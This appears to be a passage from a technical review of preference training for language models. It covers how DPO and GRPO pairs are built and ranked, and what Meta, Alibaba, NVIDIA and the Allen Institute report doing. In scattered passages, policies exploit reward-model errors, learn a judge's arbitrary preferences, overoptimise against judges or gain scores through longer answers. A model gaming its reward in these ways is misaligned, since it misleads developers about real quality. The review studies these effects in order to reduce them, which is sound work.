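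Doubling a short list is a weak test of candidate expansion. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 400 answers per prompt. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B: a base model that they fine-tuned themselves and the developer's instruction-tuned model. They sampled each policy's answers to UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.8, scored them with ArmoRM, an open reward model, and then ran one round of DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

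The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Answers per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Going from two answers to five raised the instruction-tuned Mistral's win rate from 22.0% to 31.0% and improved the other three models too. Lists longer than about 20 answers did slightly worse. The fine-tuned Llama base model's results fluctuated, the Mistral base model's declined, and the instruction-tuned Mistral's improved a little before declining.

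Xiao and colleagues also compared their 42.0% win rate with 400 answers to the 48.2% that Meng, Xia and Chen had reported for the same model with five. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because Xiao and colleagues' own run with five answers reached only 45.2%. The 3.2-point fall between their own two runs isn't conclusive, because AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and each win rate therefore has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Stronger evidence for a decline is that all three runs with 60 or more answers scored below the runs with five and 20.

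#### Which pair to train on

To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues changed which two answers they took from each list. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt and marked seven positions: the lowest score, the highest, and the answers nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven positions give 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 policies from each of the four models, on lists of 200. They repeated 11 of the pairs with lists of 400 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with these win rates:

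| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Training on pairs with close scores worked badly. With lists of 200, preferring the answer near μ + 2σ to the one near μ + σ gave only 34.63%, though this was still better than no training. Wrong labels could be part of the reason. In the normal-noise model, the higher-scored answer is worse 24% of the time when two scores differ by one standard deviation, but only 0.2% of the time when they differ by four. Another likely reason is that both answers in these pairs are good, so training makes the policy less likely to give answers that it should give.

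Surprisingly, replacing the lowest-scored answer with one near μ − 2σ raised the win rate by 7 to 11 points. Answers anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ worked about equally well.

#### Reward-model error or uninformative answers

Reward-model error is one possible reason for the decline with long lists. Random errors don't explain it, because under random error the order of the best-vs-worst pair becomes more reliable as the list grows. The results also count against rare but very large errors at the top of the list. A longer list is more likely to contain a badly overrated answer that wins, so if such errors caused the decline, replacing the top answer with one near μ + 2σ should have helped. The replacement lowered the win rate by about 7 points when the rejected answer was near μ + σ, and changed it by between −2.7 and +1.6 points with the four lower-scored choices of rejected answer. An error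 at the bottom of the list is harder to rule out. The lowest-scored of 400 answers might sometimes be a good one that ArmoRM badly underrates. Xiao and colleagues did not measure the true quality of the answers at either extreme.

They blame overfitting instead. Training on pairs of the best and worst candidates reached the lowest loss of the six pairings they tracked, but produced a worse policy than several pairings with a higher loss. The best and worst candidates were evidently very easy for the policy to distinguish.

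Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, note that the gap between the highest and lowest of K scores grows roughly like 2σ√(2 log K), and conclude that the loss saturates and the learning signal fades. But the reward model's scores don't appear in the DPO loss, and the implicit scores that do are all zero at the start of training. A wide gap alone doesn't explain the results either. If scores are roughly normal, the highest of 400 is about 3σ above the mean μ and the lowest about 3σ below. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with one near μ − 2σ therefore gives a gap of about 5σ, as does pairing one near μ + 2σ with the lowest, but the win rate was 49.1% for the first pairing and 39.4% for the second.

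So the lowest-scored answers themselves seem to be the problem. The worst of 400 attempts is probably broken in some way, such as cut off or off topic, and a policy that rarely writes such answers gains little from learning to avoid them. This explanation also fits the trade-off between margin and connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues analysed. A weak KL penalty may have added to the problem. Three of the four models used β = 0.01, while the instruction-tuned Mistral, whose results rose before they fell, used β = 0.1.

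A fairly cheap experiment would help distinguish between the two explanations. People or a stronger judge could check whether best-vs-worst pairs from lists of five and lists of 400 are in the right order. If the labels from the longer lists were more accurate, wrong labels could not be the cause.

#### Keeping the rejected answer ordinary

Xiao and colleagues propose using the best of all K answers as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the answer scoring near μ − 2σ, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.16σ below the mean. This difference should matter little, since rejecting the answer near μ − σ worked nearly as well.

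With this rule, results improved for all four models as K rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop between 100 and 200 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also improved and then levelled off with a second reward model from the Skywork family. Scores on four academic benchmarks did not fall below the starting model's.

Generating 80 times as many answers brought a modest gain. Xiao and colleagues' headline result with 400 answers is 49.1%, which matches the score of their run with the rejected answer near μ − 2σ and so may not come from the worst-of-five rule. It is 3.9 points higher than their own run with five answers and 0.9 points higher than Meng and colleagues' five-answer run. Meng and colleagues also reached 53.7% with five answers by using SimPO, a loss that uses no reference model and corrects for length. Changing the loss therefore raised the score more than sampling hundreds of answers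 did, although the 400-answer DPO model scored slightly higher on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, by 37.3% to 36.5%.

#### Stopping early

Developers can sample fewer answers by stopping when one is good enough instead of always sampling K. Suppose the scores for a prompt are normally distributed and the developer knows their mean and standard deviation. Stopping at the first answer that scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean takes 15 answers on average, and the chosen answer scores 1.94 standard deviations above the mean on average. Sampling a fixed number of answers and taking the best would require 23 or 24 to reach the same average score, so stopping early saves about a third of the sampling.

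The saving would be smaller in practice, because the developer has to estimate the mean and spread from the first few answers, and because generating answers one after another uses graphics processors less efficiently than generating them in a batch. About one prompt in 20 would still need more than 43 answers. The rule works well with using the worst of the first five answers as the rejected one, because then only the search for a good chosen answer has to continue. The rule doesn't make the scores more accurate, so a badly overrated answer would stop the search just as an excellent one would.

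### Similar answers that grow longer

Xiao and colleagues trained for only one round. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied another problem, which arises when training continues for more rounds. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and PairRM, a reward model that compares answers in pairs.

The first experiment compared training on the answers already in UltraFeedback, which came from many models, with training on the policy's own answers. PairRM ranked the answers in both cases. Using the policy's own answers raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.8% to 23.7%. The uncorrected win rate rose three times as much, from 16.4% to 25.2%, because the model trained on its own answers also wrote 35% longer ones.

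Shen and colleagues then split the same total number of pairs into more and smaller rounds, using a fresh policy to write the answers in each. More rounds gave better and more stable results, though shrinking rounds below 20,000 pairs helped little. But the answers grew even longer. The earlier calculations for repeated rounds predict this combination when a frozen judge favours length.

Shen and colleagues suspect a different cause, the similarity of the candidates. They converted each answer to a vector that represents its meaning, then compared the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. The average similarity was 0.86 for pairs from the policy and 0.64 for pairs from UltraFeedback. They argue that similar answers are hard for a reward model to rank, and that DPO then trains too strongly on differences that mean little. This is plausible, but they did not measure PairRM's accuracy on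 the similar pairs, and the experiments don't distinguish this cause from a preference for length.

Their remedy changes how much each pair counts. Let s_ref be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, under the reference model, and let s be the same quantity under the policy. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(s − s_ref)). Shen and colleagues multiply s_ref by 1 + α, so that the gradient for a pair has the weight

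$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_{\text{ref}}-s)+\alpha\beta\,s_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Each round starts with the latest policy as the reference model, so s equals s_ref at first. Ordinary DPO then gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while the new loss gives it σ(αβ·s_ref). With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a pair has a weight of 0.73 if s_ref is 20, meaning the reference model favours the chosen answer, and 0.27 if s_ref is −20, meaning it favours the rejected one. The new loss therefore gives more weight to pairs that the reward model and the reference model rank the same way.

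This works partly as a length penalty. A longer answer usually has a lower total probability, because each additional word multiplies the total by a factor below one. The weight therefore tends to be larger when the chosen answer is the shorter one (the correlation between s_ref and the difference in length was −0.47). The full method, AIPO, adds a term that raises the probability of chosen answers to guard against the likelihood displacement described earlier.

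After several rounds of training from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO had a length-corrected win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, another iterative method with the same prompts and judge, and AIPO's answers were slightly shorter. With the older Mistral model, AIPO led by only 29.6% to 28.5%, and its answers were 12% longer. Shen and colleagues picked the round with the best Arena-Hard score for each model, which inflates the results somewhat. Because of its weighting, AIPO learns more slowly than DPO when the reward model is right and the policy is wrong.

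### Selecting a pair before labelling it

In most of these experiments, the reward model both selects the two answers for training and decides which is better. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) separated the two steps in *PILAF* because they wanted a method for human labellers, who might compare two answers per prompt but not eight. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogue data and simulated the labellers with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

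In this version of best-of-8, the policy wrote eight answers, and the simulated labeller compared the two with the highest and lowest implicit scores under the policy. PILAF instead generates more varied pairs directly. Half of the time, it draws both answers from the policy. The other half, it draws one answer from a version of the policy moved slightly further from the reference model and the other from a version moved slightly back toward it. It creates these versions by mixing the raw outputs of the policy and the reference model at each word, in proportions set by β.

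The table gives the final results. In the iterative setting, Feng and colleagues collected a full set of new pairs and trained on it. In the online setting, they generated new pairs at every training step. Higher (less negative) rewards and lower KL divergences are better.

| Source of the pair | Generation cost per pair | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Online: reward | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
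| Two answers from the policy | 2 | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Highest and lowest of eight | 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | 2 | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | 3 | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

Selecting from eight answers reduced drift in both settings. In the online setting, the KL divergence was just over half that of ordinary two-answer sampling, but the reward was also lower. The DPO weighting probably explains this. Picking by implicit score gives a pair the policy already separates widely, and DPO makes only a small update when the label agrees with the policy. Picking by the reward model's scores has no such effect, so these runs don't show that best-vs-worst selection by a reward model also reduces drift.

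In the online setting, best-of-8 and PILAF reached similar rewards at equal KL divergence. PILAF made more progress in the same number of steps and used less than half as much compute for generation. In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training.

Feng and colleagues' theory favors close pairs, but it assumes a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it need not contradict the experiments on close pairs. Under that model, the amount that a label reveals about the two answers is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the judge prefers the first one. This is 0.25 for two equally good answers and only 0.045 when one scores 3 higher, so close comparisons are the most informative. A label also reveals more if the answers affect the policy's parameters in very different ways. Over many labels, such a judge's verdicts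 on a close pair split nearly evenly. A frozen reward model, as in Xiao and colleagues' runs, instead gives a close pair a doubtful label that no later label corrects.

The Skywork model that labelled the pairs also measured the final rewards, so the comparison shows how efficiently each method learns a reward model's preferences but not what happens when the reward model is wrong.

### Ranking by comparison and by vote

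Developers can also keep the same candidates and improve the ranking, for example by combining several reward models in an ensemble. A generative reward model, which compares two answers by generating written reasoning and then a choice, can provide extra judgments with fewer resources. Its reasoning varies between runs, so repeating a comparison and taking the majority choice can remove some random error, unlike rescoring an answer with an ordinary reward model.

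GRPO needs a number for each answer, however. The usual solution compares every answer with one reference answer and takes the probability that the judge names the new one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, point out that this probability tends to collapse toward 0 or 1 once the judge has written out its reasoning, and that it measures the judge's confidence, not the size of the difference in quality. They build the reward from comparisons in two other ways:

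- In *self-competitive ranking*, the judge compares the policy's answers with one another, and each answer's reward is its number of wins.
- In *anchor-guided ranking*, the judge compares each answer with a set of anchors, which are answers from a fixed reference policy. The reward is the number of anchors that the answer beats.

Comparisons within the group can contradict each other. Suppose answer A beats B in seven of eight votes, B beats C in six, and C beats A in five. Each answer has one win, so all three get the same reward, which gives GRPO no information about their order. Wang and colleagues repair such cycles with the Kemeny rule, a method from voting theory that picks the order that disagrees with the fewest votes. Their fast approximation accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any that would close a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, then discards the 5–3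 vote for C over A, which leaves the order A, B, C.

They tested both forms on a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the runs with 8-billion-parameter reward models. In the first and third results columns, the policy wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, with reasoning | AlpacaEval 2, without | MATH-500, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 23.7 | 38.8 |
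| Ordinary scoring model | 33.2 | 30.1 | 42.0 |
| Probability against one answer | 35.8 | 32.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 34.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes and repair | 40.0 | 34.8 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 35.2 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 34.8 | 48.6 |

Counting wins helped more than voting did. Wang and colleagues tested two policy settings and two sizes of reward model, and across these, counting wins raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by an average of 3.8 points over the probability method. Adding voting raised scores by another 1.1 points on average but required eight times as much judging, and the score fell in one of the eight cases. For the within-group method, Wang and colleagues used voting and cycle repair only together, so the separate effects of voting and cycle repair are unknown.

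Some of the advantage of counting wins may come from making more comparisons rather than from ranking itself. The probability method makes one comparison per answer, while within-group ranking compares each of eight answers with the other seven. Wang and colleagues found that more votes and more anchors both improved results, with diminishing returns. Using 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and with 256 anchors, results levelled off or fell slightly.

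### What the comparisons cost

Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to use fewer judgments for large groups. Comparing every pair of K answers takes K(K−1)/2 judgments, while comparing each answer with n anchors takes K × n, which grows in proportion to K. Anchors therefore need fewer judgments only when n is below (K−1)/2, which means very few anchors for lists of ordinary length. The table gives the number of calls to the judge for one prompt. The last row is an average over training, and the other rows follow from the definitions.

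| Method | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer once | 8 | 16 |
| Comparing every pair | 28 | 120 |
| Comparing every pair, eight votes | 224 | 960 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 128 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 1,024 |
| RankBuffer | about 9 | – |

A sorting method can skip comparisons whose results it can infer from others, so it would need roughly 24 comparisons for the shorter list and 64 for the longer one. But without the skipped comparisons, it can't detect the contradictions that the repair step is meant to fix.

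*RankBuffer* (2026) reuses earlier judgments to bring the compute needed for ranking close to that of simple scoring. For each prompt, it keeps an ordered list of anchors, initially four. When the policy writes eight new answers, the judge is given all the anchors at once and places each new answer in their order. If several answers fall between the same two anchors, the judge ranks them against one another in a single call. The method then converts the complete order of the eight answers into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1 for GRPO.

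The anchors change as the policy improves. If new answers rank above the top anchor, the best of them becomes the new top anchor. If new answers rank below the bottom anchor, the worst of them becomes the new bottom anchor. If three or more answers fall into one gap, the middle one becomes an anchor. Anchors between the top and bottom ones eventually drop out if they no longer have new answers next to them. The average list grew from 4 anchors to about 7.5 over four passes through 1,000 prompts.

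The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the judge was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. *RankBuffer* averaged 57.27 over four benchmarks, against 53.44 for the best method that scores each answer separately. It nearly matched RRC's within-group ranking with less than half as many judging tokens. Placing a new answer uses more tokens than scoring it alone, because each call must include all the anchors.

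Evenly spaced rewards have the weakness described earlier for win rates. GRPO's advantages always take the same eight values, from −1.43 to 1.43, even if the answers are almost equally good. *RankBuffer* presents these distinct levels as a benefit, because scores given to each answer separately often cluster and give GRPO little to learn from. But scores can also cluster because the answers are similar in quality. RRC's anchors handle that case better, since answers that beat the same number of anchors receive the same reward.

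The benchmark results can't settle whether the forced distinctions are real, because the same model judged the answers in training and in all four evaluations. The policy's scores would rise whether it truly improved or only learned that judge's arbitrary preferences. Its AlpacaEval 2 score from this judge rose from 31.11 to 82.80, a jump large enough to suggest that it may have learned some of those preferences.

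It is also unclear whether updating the anchors helps. Freezing the list after the first pass lowered the average from 57.27 to 55.01 when the initial anchors came from a public dataset of ranked answers. When they came from the policy's own answers, freezing the list raised the average from 55.34 to 56.54 and used a fifth fewer tokens. These opposite effects of one to two points suggest that ordinary variation between runs may be about that large. If so, the small differences between the ranking methods also mean little.

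## What model developers report doing

Companies and institutes that train large models describe their training methods in technical reports. If several teams adopted a safeguard, they evidently found it worthwhile, but that doesn't prove they needed it, because developers rarely publish failed runs and seldom train a large model twice to test one safeguard. The few comparisons they do publish deserve more weight than their descriptions of what they did.

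### Rankings in the recipes of 2024

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. People compared answers from two different models and rated the preferred one as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta used only the pairs in the top two grades for DPO and for training the reward model. Discarding the other pairs saved only training compute, because they had already been labeled.

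The reward model ranked longer lists, typically 10 to 30 answers from the latest policy, and Meta used only the top answer from each list for ordinary fine-tuning. This division suits the two methods, whether or not Meta planned it, because close calls waste more training in DPO than in fine-tuning on the best answer. It may also have a drawback, because the reward model was trained only on clear differences, while the answers it ranked came from a single policy and probably included many close ones.

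Meta also checked that answers to non-English prompts were in the right language before the reward model could select them. It added a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that raises the probability of chosen answers to counteract likelihood displacement. It removed formatting tokens from the loss because they appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so DPO tries to raise and lower their probability at once. Meta suspected that this conflict made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

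When Meta filtered its fine-tuning data, it found that the reward model's scores often disagreed with quality ratings from Llama 3. Meta kept examples that scored highly on either measure, because this recovered the most good examples on an internal test. Meta's rule loses fewer good examples than the conservative ensembles described earlier, but it keeps more examples that one scorer overrates.

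In 2024, Alibaba trained Qwen2 with DPO, first on a fixed dataset and then online, using pairs of the best and worst responses as ranked by a reward model. It used an optimiser meant to limit the damage to the model's other abilities. For Qwen2.5, it kept offline DPO but switched the online stage to GRPO.

Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA described a similar procedure in *HelpSteer2* (2024) and reported results before and after each stage. They collected two answers to each of 10,681 prompts and had at least three people rate each answer. For their first DPO run, they dropped every pair with identical helpfulness ratings, which left 7,221 training pairs, or about 71% of the training set. They then sampled 10 answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The score was a weighted sum of the reward model's ratings (0.65 × helpfulness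 + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence), using the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 7.96 | 32.87 | 39.6 | 60.3% |
| DPO on human-rated pairs | 8.04 | 30.70 | 41.8 | 63.2% |
| Then DPO on best and worst of 10 | 8.09 | 29.17 | 42.5 | 63.3% |
| SteerLM 2.0, using all 10 answers | 8.28 | 29.93 | 39.1 | 59.1% |

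Wang and colleagues say that the ten-answer round gave a further boost, but its effects are hard to distinguish from noise. It lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.5 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4. It raised the Arena-Hard score by 0.7 points, and each score's 95% interval extends about 2 points either way. They did not test keeping the tied pairs.

SteerLM 2.0, the method in the last row, uses the whole list. It calculates the share of probability that each of the ten answers should have according to the reward model, w, and the share it has under the current policy, b. The update is

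$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(w_i-b_i)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x),$$

so training raises an answer's probability only if its share is too small. Unlike a loss based on rank, this gives a tiny difference in score a tiny effect. It produced the best MT-Bench score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to learning from small differences among ten mostly similar answers. But they also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep, and SteerLM 2.0 did worse than the DPO models on Arena-Hard and TruthfulQA.

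### Making the difference larger on purpose

Some later teams still built DPO pairs with a reward model. The team behind Bielik 11B v2, a Polish language model, used one to select pairs with "an appropriate level of distinction" between the two answers. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) warns of likelihood displacement, especially when the two answers are very similar. The team considered a DPO variant that penalises it, and also tried PPO with their reward model, which did no better than DPO.

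The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using an in-house reward model to score a model's sampled answers to writing prompts. The developers found preference training most useful for tasks where it is easier to tell good answers from bad than to list what a good answer must contain. They needed no ranking for safety prompts because they used a system prompt to make the model refuse, then paired that refusal with its ordinary answer.

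The Allen Institute for AI built most of the preference pairs for Olmo 3, a family of open models, without a scorer. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a method called *delta learning*, in which a strong model writes the chosen answer and a weak one writes the rejected answer. The strong model, Qwen3 32B, averaged 83.2 on a set of reasoning benchmarks, and the weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, averaged 35.1. The weak model will sometimes write the better answer, but such a large gap should make wrong labels rare. Neither answer comes from the policy, so the method gives up the benefits of online sampling.

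The contrast between chosen and rejected answers mattered more than the quality of the chosen ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

The institute also tested several sources of pairs for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning stage. A GPT model judged the lists of candidates from several language models. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

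| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting model) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New lists with a newer judge, mostly from strong models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models in every list | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Delta learning, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

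Better candidates and a better judge brought no improvement on their own. The developers suspect that the candidates were all too good for the chosen and rejected answers to differ meaningfully. Adding weak candidates and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average score by 2 points and improved scores on eight of the nine benchmarks. Combining the two kinds of pair added the last 2.8 points, but about two-thirds of that gain came from a single benchmark, BigBench-Hard.

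This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that using the worst of hundreds of answers as the rejected one was harmful. A weak model's ordinary answer is more likely than a policy's worst attempt in 400 to contain mistakes that a stronger policy can still learn to avoid.

Delta learning may not transfer to every model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested it on OLMo2-1B and found that using answers from one strong and one weak model underperformed, even with the prompts designed for OLMo2-1B. In one setting, drawing answers from many pairs of models raised the average benchmark gain from 0.55% to 1.45%, though most of that increase came from one benchmark.

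#### Limiting length

Large models also write longer answers than small ones, so delta learning can teach a policy to be wordy. In a fifth of the Olmo 3 delta-learning pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the judged pairs, it was at least 538 tokens longer. For chat prompts, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

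This filter lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise one. Later reinforcement learning was also steadier and ended with better results when it started from the length-controlled model. The developers suggest that a concise model makes better use of the fixed number of tokens allowed per answer in that stage.

More pairs did not always help either. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic benchmark stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The team treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

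### Rewards that a program can check

The reports of 2025 and 2026 rely less on a single learned scorer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward for general tasks and gives a reason for each:

- Rules check things like format and explicit instructions. They are precise, which helps to prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.
- A language model grades answers against a reference answer. This avoids marking a correct answer wrong because of its form.
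- A reward model trained on human preferences scores answers to prompts with no reference. It covers a wider range of requests.

Developers still use reward models to score responses to prompts that have no rule or reference answer. Errors in the scores are hardest to detect on these prompts.

Meta found that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own coding answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs against tests and sent failures back to the model for correction. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

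Olmo 3 trains first on ranked pairs, then with checkable rewards. In the final stage, programs check mathematical answers, run code against tests and verify that answers follow explicit instructions, while a language model scores chat answers between 0 and 1. The training method is a form of GRPO that drops any group of answers with identical rewards. Like Dr. GRPO, it skips the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that questions with little spread in their rewards don't get too much weight.

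The developers tested whether the DPO stage was still useful. On a set of reasoning benchmarks, the fine-tuned model averaged 70.1. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the smaller gaps are uncertain, but DPO was evidently still useful.

Training with checkable rewards can improve some scores while others fall. The final training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct raised its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 35.2 to 67.8, but its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. The training mixture included chat prompts scored by a judge, so the omission of chat can't explain the drop.

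*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with checkable or rubric-based rewards as a standard stage of training. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge applies one at a time. The paper reports training an NVIDIA model on expert-built tasks without a KL penalty. One run raised the model's score on a software engineering benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%.

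### Judges in place of scoring models

For open-ended chat, NVIDIA replaced ordinary reward models with generative ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry models, which should make them harder to exploit. NVIDIA trained its generative reward model from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Given two answers, the reward model writes out their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. NVIDIA showed it every training pair in both orders so that it would not learn to favour an answer because of its position.

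For NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt. The developers chose this method for the quality of its signal, despite the computation it required. They also adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a method that needs only one comparison per answer. The judge compares each answer with a fixed answer from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B-it, and the reward is the average of the judge's scores on separate criteria. This replaced an earlier scheme that compared the policy's answers with one another in a cycle. That scheme presumably needed no more comparisons, so saving computation may not explain the change. With a fixed opponent, an answer's score doesn't depend on which of the policy's other answers it is compared with. But once most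 answers beat the opponent easily, winning is weak evidence of which answer is best. Averaging over several criteria may help to separate them.

#### Do judges train better policies?

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by training the same policy, Qwen3-8B, on real users' prompts with two ordinary scoring models and with a prompted Qwen3-8B as the judge.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard 2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing |
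|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1 | 65.1 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 70.9 | 71.2 | 25.4 | 57.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 72.3 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 71.4 | 77.1 | 32.7 | 61.9 |

The policy trained with the judge scored highest on every measure, most clearly on hard prompts. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 nearly disappears after correcting for length, which suggests that part of the gain came from longer answers. The judge was also the model that the policy started from, while the Skywork model came from the Llama family. Malik and colleagues found that policies performed poorly when trained with some reward models of a different origin, so the judge's advantage may not come entirely from generating a judgment in words. The Skywork model had the highest average on RewardBench 2, yet the policy trained with it scored lowest on two of these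 four measures.

Which kind of scorer is better may also depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that ordinary scoring models were more accurate on benchmarks than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary models gained little from growing to 70 billion, whereas the generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. That favours generative scorers for companies that can afford to run large ones on every answer.

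Policies can overoptimize against judges too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy optimized against a specially trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before deciding reached a peak gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy optimized against an off-the-shelf version of the judge had a lower peak but was rated higher at step 460, at 542. Training a judge that answers without reasoning gave a more lasting benefit, with a peak of 961 against 476 for the off-the-shelf version. In a separate test, the most accurate judge did not necessarily produce the best policy.
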